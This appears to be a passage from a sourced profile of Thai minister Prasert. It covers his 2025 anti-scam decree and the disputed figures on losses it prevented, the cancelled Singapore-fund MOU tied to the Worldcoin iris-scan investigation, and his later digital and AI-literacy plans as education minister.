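Prasert's largest legal change was a second emergency decree, which amended the first and took effect on 13 April 2025. The cabinet issues such a decree itself, and parliament votes on it afterwards. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Regulation on Technology Crimes* sets out its main duties:

- Banks, payment firms and digital-asset businesses must share information about suspicious accounts. They must also refuse, suspend or close accounts when a new anti-crime centre in the DES Ministry orders it.
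- Telecom operators must filter text messages for scams and cut off services used for crime when the telecoms regulator tells them to.
- Social media platforms must follow standards for preventing technology crime, which ETDA was to draw up.

A company that ignores an order from the centre faces a fine of up to 500,000 baht, and a director responsible for the failure can go to prison for up to a year. The decree also made it a crime to collect or use personal data for fraud, and anyone who trades in such data faces up to five years in prison.

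The decree's most disputed provision makes banks, telecom operators and platforms share a victim's losses unless they can prove that they followed their regulator's standards. The decree sets no fixed shares. Prasert said that courts would decide which party was more at fault, and that a case would go through one court instead of three (The Nation, *New decree next month*, 2025). The central bank said that victims whose own negligence caused the loss might have to bear all of it (Banchongduang, *Users share responsibility in financial fraud decree*, 2025).

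Courts had already made banks pay in some cases. In one, a customer entered their password on a fake bank website, and thieves moved almost 1.1 million baht out of the account in 12 transfers overnight. The Supreme Court ordered the bank to repay half, because it should have noticed the pattern. But Khanpruksa found no ruling on a bank's liability when victims had made the transfer themselves, and the decree matters most for these victims.

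Companies and rights groups objected while the decree was still a draft. *Platforms, banks in Thailand to share cybercrime liability under new decree* (Tun-atiruj, 2025) reported that industry found the thresholds for liability unclear and feared that people would exploit them. Rights groups feared that companies would intrude on users' privacy to protect themselves from claims.

The final text made some concessions to the companies. It excluded most digital platforms from the definition of a covered business, dropped a wider definition of technology crime and let each regulator write its own rules on suspending accounts, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Amends Emergency Decree on Technology Crime* (2025). Social media platforms remained jointly liable. The thresholds were still unclear when the decree took effect because regulators had not yet issued the standards they depended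 on.

ETDA's first proposals for social media, in May, included checking users' identities before they could post, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Seeks Comments On Draft Safe Harbor Rules For Social Media Platforms* (2025). The rules that took effect on 5 July mainly required platforms to remove content within 24 hours of an official notice and report what they had done, according to MLex's *Thailand implements 24-hour takedown obligation for social-media platforms* (2025).

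The privacy objection was answered less fully. Data sharing under the decree is exempt from Thailand's data protection law, and banks and officials can act on suspicion without asking a judge. Utchin accepts that short freezes protect victims and are a reasonable limit on property rights. But she worries that the grounds for suspicion are vague, that shared data can leak, and that an innocent account holder may look guilty before any trial. She recommends an independent committee to review orders, a right of appeal and public reporting.

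The decree also allowed the Anti-Money Laundering Office to return stolen money without waiting for a court case. In May 2026 the ministry was preparing to bring the detailed rules into force on 12 August, according to Thairath Online's *Ministry of Digital Economy Reports Scam Losses Decline* (2026). That date was 16 months after the decree and nearly a year after Prasert left the ministry.

### The 5.8 billion baht claim and the 2026 figures

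On 23 July 2025 Prasert said the decree had prevented about 5.8 billion baht in losses in its first three months. Between 14 April and 20 July the authorities blocked 19,676 gambling addresses and 14,143 scam addresses and suspended 181,989 bank accounts, according to MLex's *Thailand credits new cybercrime law with preventing $180 million in losses* (2025). The Nation's *New decree prevented damages from online scams* (2025) gives the exact sum as 5.895 billion baht and reports 88,995 cases.

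Over 98 days, that is 60 million baht a day. According to figures the government released a year later, callers to the hotline reported losing 59 million baht a day from February to September 2025. The two rates are so close that the 5.895 billion is very probably what victims lost, relabelled as savings, as the 19 billion was earlier. To estimate the amount prevented, the ministry would have needed to show how much money banks froze, or what losses would have been without the decree.

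The later figures come from Thairath Online's *Government Cracks Down on Scammers, Highlights Hotline 1441 Success* (2026). The table lists them beside figures from the hotline's first year, counting the 19 billion baht as losses.

| Period | Calls per day | Suspensions per 100 calls | Reported losses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 – October 2024 | 3,215 | 30 | 52 million baht |
| February – September 2025 | 3,519 | 42 | 59 million baht |
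| October 2025 – May 2026 | 3,992 | 38 | 50 million baht |

Prasert was minister for nearly all of the second period and none of the third. The government's spokeswoman pointed out that losses fell by 15% from the second period to the third, even though calls increased. But daily losses were almost unchanged from the first year. Growing awareness of the hotline may hide some real improvement, since people now call it about scams they would once have reported only to the police or not at all.

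Losses fell most steeply later, from about 2.1 billion baht in March 2026 to 530 million in June. Thairath Online attributed this drop to data sharing between five agencies. The 2023 decree had required banks to share such data and the 2025 decree extended the duty, so Prasert's law may have helped. But the drop began more than five months after he left office, under a successor who was adding his own measures.

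## How did his term end, and what followed?

Prasert lost the digital ministry when the Constitutional Court dismissed Paetongtarn as prime minister, which also removed her whole cabinet. The case was unrelated to his work and arose from her phone call about a border dispute with Hun Sen, Cambodia's former prime minister, on 15 June 2025. In a recording leaked three days later, she called him "uncle" and spoke of a Thai army commander in the border region as an opponent. The Bhumjaithai Party, the second-largest in her coalition, left the government on the evening of the leak.

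A group of senators asked the court to remove her for breaching ethical standards, the ground on which it had removed Srettha a year earlier. On 1 July the judges suspended her while they considered the petition. Phumtham soon became acting prime minister, and Prasert kept his posts. On 29 August the court voted six to three to dismiss her.

The ministers stayed on as caretakers for three weeks. On 5 September the House elected Anutin Charnvirakul, the leader of Bhumjaithai, as prime minister. The People's Party, the successor to Move Forward, gave him the votes he needed but stayed out of his cabinet and made him promise to dissolve the House within four months. Pheu Thai went into opposition.

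Chaichanok Chidchob took over the DES Ministry on 19 September. He was 35, the secretary-general of Bhumjaithai and the son of former minister Newin Chidchob. He inherited from Prasert a newly endorsed AI plan, an unfinished AI law and an anti-scam decree that still lacked some of its detailed rules.

### The agreement with a Singapore fund

Two months later Chaichanok cancelled an agreement from Prasert's first year in office. On 27 March 2024 the ministry had signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with Prime Opportunity Fund VCC, an investment fund registered in Singapore. The two sides planned a Thailand International Digital Business and Finance Centre (TIDC), a pilot zone where companies would operate under special rules supervised by the ministry. Wisit, then permanent secretary, signed for the ministry, and Prasert attended the ceremony.

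Chaichanok set out the history in November 2025, as reported in Thairath Online's *Evidence and Timeline Reveal Ministry of Digital Economy-Singapore Fund MOU Greenlights Iris* (2025). The earliest trace he found was from 25 March 2024, when the minister's secretary sent the document to the ministry's foreign affairs division. The next day the ministry asked three bodies for their opinions:

- The Foreign Ministry and the Council of State replied that the MOU had to comply with Thai law. It was therefore not an international treaty and did not need cabinet approval.
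- The Office of the Attorney General replied on 27 March. It was concerned that the text gave all intellectual property to the developers, and proposed a change that would give Thailand some of the benefit.

The ministry signed that same day. Chaichanok's timeline does not show whether it changed the clause first.

Bangkok Post's *DSI accepts crypto case as ministry ditches MOU* (2025) reports that the MOU was drafted and signed within three days. The timeline shows only that the text passed through the ministry in three days, since somebody had already written it by 25 March. The three outside bodies still had at most two days to consider it.

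The speed was one of Chaichanok's reasons for cancelling the MOU on 20 November 2025. According to Nation Thailand's *DES forwards suspicious documents to DSI in Singapore MOU case* (2025), he also said people involved in the deal had links to global money laundering and call-centre scams. He worried that the project's planned "sport trading" could enable illegal online gambling, and he wanted to stop anyone from using the government's name to gain credibility.

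The companies had made some use of the ministry's name. In May 2024 TIDC asked to add currency trading and several kinds of derivatives to the project. The ministry replied that the MOU was already broad enough, but told TIDC to work with the relevant regulators and obey the law. In October a consultancy working for TIDC asked to put the ministry's logo on its website, and began using it two days later. A company can show an MOU to customers and investors, even though it is not a licence. Chaichanok said this MOU had "essentially endorsed" companies that later took part in iris scanning.

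### The iris-scan case

The scanning was part of Worldcoin, now called World, a project run by the company Tools for Humanity. A device called an Orb scans a person's iris to confirm that they are human, and participants receive cryptocurrency. More than 1.2 million people in Thailand were scanned. An expert committee found that the service had not fully disclosed its purpose, since it had asked for consent only to verify that people were human, although the system could also identify them. In November 2025 the authorities ordered the companies to stop collecting iris data and delete what they held.

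The TIDC companies are the link to the MOU. In January 2025 TIDC Worldverse, which Chaichanok described as a subsidiary in the TIDC group, asked ETDA for permission to run the iris project's activities in Thailand. ETDA refused within ten days. The Personal Data Protection Committee, the national privacy regulator, refused a similar request in February, but the scanning went ahead.

These refusals partly support Prasert's position by showing that the MOU did not entitle the companies to a permit. Chaichanok said correspondence between the minister and the company confirmed that the activities had continued. The only such letter in Chaichanok's timeline is a June 2025 one from TIDC to Prasert, which proposed talks and mentioned the Worldcoin projects. It is evidence of what the company wanted, but not of how Prasert responded.

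The Department of Special Investigation (DSI), the Justice Ministry agency that investigates major crimes, took up the iris scans as a special case in December 2025, after the privacy regulator referred the matter to it. The suspected offence falls under section 14 of the Computer Crimes Act, which covers entering false or misleading information into a computer system. On 30 January, DSI (2026) reported that the companies behind the scanning had links to the MOU and to TIDC.

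According to the same statement, the DES Ministry had reviewed the MOU and found evidence that its implementation did not comply with its terms. This is consistent with Prasert's claim that the text did not allow iris scanning, but it also raises the question of how closely the ministry supervised the project. If investigators find wrongdoing by officials, the DSI must pass the case to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which examines alleged misconduct by office-holders.

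### Who ordered the signing?

Wisit told the DSI that the order had come from politicians. He said the minister's office had instructed civil servants to proceed, and that they had obtained the minister's approval before he signed. He also said he had followed procedure, did not know the details and did not personally know the fund's signatory or any of the TIDC companies. Thairath Online's *DSI to Summon Prasert Over Ministry of Digital Economy-Singapore MOU* (2025) reported this testimony on 20 December.

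By then Prasert had given his fullest public defence, in Thairath Online's *Prasert Confirms MOU Between DE and Singapore Firm Shows No Favoritism* (2025). He said he had reviewed the MOU after the press reports and found that it had passed through the proper channels, including the three outside bodies. He said it gave no private party special privileges, required everything to comply with Thai law and left other agencies to decide on their own permits. Its purpose, he said, was to develop a business hub, promote innovation and improve skills, in line with government policy.

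He also had to explain photographs of the ceremony that showed him with Benjamin Mauerberger, also known as Ben Smith, whom Bangkok Post's *Prasert stands by now-cancelled MoU* (2025) describes as an alleged money launderer. Prasert said he did not know Mauerberger personally and had no part in arranging who came. In Thairath Online's *Prasert Affirms Integrity in MOU Signing with Ben Smith* (2025), he added that the two had not spoken and that he had attended only as a witness, at Wisit's invitation, as ministers often did.

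Prasert testified to the DSI on 23 December 2025. He told reporters that his evidence was confidential, but Thairath Online published an account of it the next day in *Prasert Testifies to DSI on DE Ministry-Singapore Company MOU* (2025). According to that account, he said that Thammanat Prompow, the agriculture minister at the time of the signing, had coordinated bringing in the Singapore investors. He said he had looked at the proposal, found that it matched government policy and told civil servants to follow the normal steps, then authorised Wisit to sign once they confirmed that the relevant agencies had approved it. He also said that he did not know the investors or the specific details of the MOU, and that the only people he knew in the press photographs were Thammanat and Narumon Pinyosinwat, then Thailand's trade representative.

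If the report is accurate, the two men agree that Prasert, as minister, approved the MOU before Wisit signed it, so he did more than "witness" it at the ceremony. Their accounts of who initiated it differ in emphasis. Wisit pointed to instructions from the minister's office, while Prasert stressed a cabinet colleague's proposal and his civil servants' assurances.

Both men also relied on procedure, which was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The replies in Chaichanok's timeline address the MOU's legal status and intellectual property, but none assesses who the investors were or where their money came from.

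Prasert was more guarded about Thammanat after documents said to contain his testimony leaked in February 2026. In Thairath Online's *Prasert Denies Leak of DSI Testimony Harms Thammanat* (2026), he declined to say whether Thammanat had introduced him to the investors, and insisted that nothing in his testimony would harm Thammanat. He also questioned whether the documents were authentic. In January, the DSI was planning to invite Thammanat and Narumon to give statements as witnesses, according to Nation Thailand's *Chaichanok vows crackdown on scammers, says probe not election-linked* (2026). Prasert said he too had testified as a witness.

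He has repeatedly called the affair political, and he has some grounds. Chaichanok was a senior figure in a rival party, and the DSI took up the case as an election was approaching. Chaichanok and the justice minister then presented its progress at a press conference nine days before the vote. But the case rests partly on the privacy regulator's findings, and it was awkward for the government because Thammanat was by then one of Anutin's deputy prime ministers. Political rivalry may explain some of the publicity, but it doesn't settle whether the suspicions are justified.

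### The drought budget and the state of both inquiries

The NACC has also been examining how the state used money from a 2025 drought-management project. This matter is separate from the MOU and does not concern the DES Ministry's digital programmes. Prasert said he had received no official notice about it and asked people to wait for the commission's findings.

On 9 March 2026 he said that both matters were still under investigation and that the authorities had charged no one in either. He threatened legal action against anyone who used them to damage him politically, according to Thairath Online's *Prasert Threatens Legal Action Against Those Spreading False Claims of Criminal Charges* (2026). He repeated that he had only witnessed the MOU and that it had nothing to do with iris scanning.

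### Back in the party office, then in the cabinet

Prasert had returned as Pheu Thai's secretary-general at the end of October 2025, when the party also chose Julapun Amornvivat as its new leader. He therefore had to answer questions about the MOU while helping to run an election campaign.

In the election on 8 February 2026, Bhumjaithai won the most seats, the People's Party came second and Pheu Thai came third. Pheu Thai had lost power to Anutin only five months earlier, but it joined his coalition. Prasert became Minister of Education on 30 March, three weeks after his statement about the two inquiries. Chaichanok, who had cancelled the MOU that Prasert had defended, remained digital minister.

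Prasert gave up his seat in parliament that summer, as he had done in 2024, but kept his ministry. The seat went to Chakraphop Penkair, who was 18th on the party list and had been a spokesman for Thaksin's government two decades earlier. Thairath Online's *Profile of Chakraphop Penkhae* (2026) reports that he took up the seat on 8 July, becoming an MP for the first time after several defeats.

### Digital policy at the Education Ministry

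When Prasert was appointed, Thairath Online expected him to use his experience at the DES Ministry to move schools away from rote learning and towards skills in technology and AI. Xinhua's *Rising education competitiveness pushes forward Thailand's reform plan* (2026) reported that in June a government spokeswoman named AI literacy, English and workforce skills as priorities, and said the authorities would work with specialists on screen-time guidelines for schools.

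She was responding to a rise of three places, to 52nd, in the education part of IMD's World Competitiveness Ranking. Prasert can take little credit for that, because he had been in office for less than three months. The indicators she cited, such as adult literacy and public spending per student, also change too slowly for a new minister to affect them in that time.

His clearest continuation of the earlier AI programme is an AI Literacy Framework, which is meant to set out the AI skills pupils should learn. On 2 December 2026 he said the ministry would hold a final meeting on it that month, then announce it formally and put it into practice in January 2027, according to Bangkokbiznews' *ศธ. เร่งเดินหน้า 5 นโยบายหลัก* (2026). A January start would leave about four months before the deadline he had set as digital minister for training 10 million AI users. The framework could matter more in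 the long run because schools reach every generation, but it will first need teachers who can use it.

He also wants to turn the ministry into a "digital organisation" that bases its policies on data. He presented the idea at an education forum on 29 August, along with plans to cut teachers' workload and let schools design more of their own teaching, according to The Active's *รมว.ศธ. ดัน Learning Span–กระจายอำนาจ– สู่ Digital Organization* (2026). The idea is similar to his promises to pool government data and move state agencies' work online. He also argued there that people should keep learning throughout their lives, partly because Thailand is ageing and technology is changing people's jobs.

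Work on teachers' paperwork was further along by December. The office that runs most state schools had cancelled seven projects and was reviewing ten more. The ministry was removing duplicate documents and linking the indicators it collects every six and 12 months. These steps could save teachers time even without new software. If the ministry digitised its forms without first removing the duplicates, teachers would still have to enter the same information twice.

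The ministry was also further developing an existing system called Thai School Lunch and expected to test central kitchens in pilot schools by March 2027. A larger reform, a new National Education Act, was still with the Council of State, which had finished checking nearly 30 of the act's sections.

How much of this Prasert can complete depends partly on the coalition. In October 2026 the opposition prepared a no-confidence debate against 18 ministers. Anutin said it was normal for Bhumjaithai to be the focus of attention and was confident Pheu Thai would stay with him, according to Thai PBS's *นายกฯ ลั่นพร้อมรับศึกซักฟอก 18 รมต.* (2026). Prasert was still education minister on 2 December, when he told officials to have the ministry's 2028 budget plans ready by 12 February.
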